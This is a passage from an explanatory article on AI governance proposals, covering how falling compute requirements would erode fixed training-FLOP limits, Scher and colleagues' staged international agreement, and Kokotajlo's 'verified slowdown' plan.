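| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

After a little over four years, training the model would take less than 10²² FLOP, and anyone could do it without permission. The fixed limits would still delay much larger models. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence needed 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods. It would then take more than eight years before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP was enough. Governments could lower the thresholds as methods improved, but Belrose warned that they would eventually have to inspect ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues consider such inspections morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

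They would prohibit research to slow the improvements that reduce how much computing AI needs. If the prohibition cut the yearly improvement from a factor of three to a factor of one and a half, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take more than eleven years instead of four. A single breakthrough could shorten that time. By the estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven when it appeared in 2017, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing that a limit on chips would hardly restrain it.

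Delay also weakens the proposal. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it then. At the rate of progress they use, a training run at the permitted maximum can now, a year later, produce what would have taken three times as much computing when they wrote. Matching DeepSeek's R1 would now take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the limit. Chips have also spread further, and the longer governments wait, the more of them inspectors would have to find.

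### A slower race as an alternative

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign such an agreement. They therefore suggest reaching it in stages, beginning with measures that build confidence and make AI development more transparent. The 2026 dialogue could become a first step, though neither government has described it as one.

A less demanding proposal appeared in July 2026, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries continue towards superintelligence slowly and under observation. Kokotajlo wants the companies to disclose everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

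Governments would give up less under Kokotajlo's plan than under a complete halt, which might make them more willing to join. But the plan has companies publish their methods so that others can trust them. A government outside the agreement could read the same publications and would then need only the chips. Scher and colleagues instead want to stop the development of better methods, because training that takes less computing power would make their limits unenforceable.
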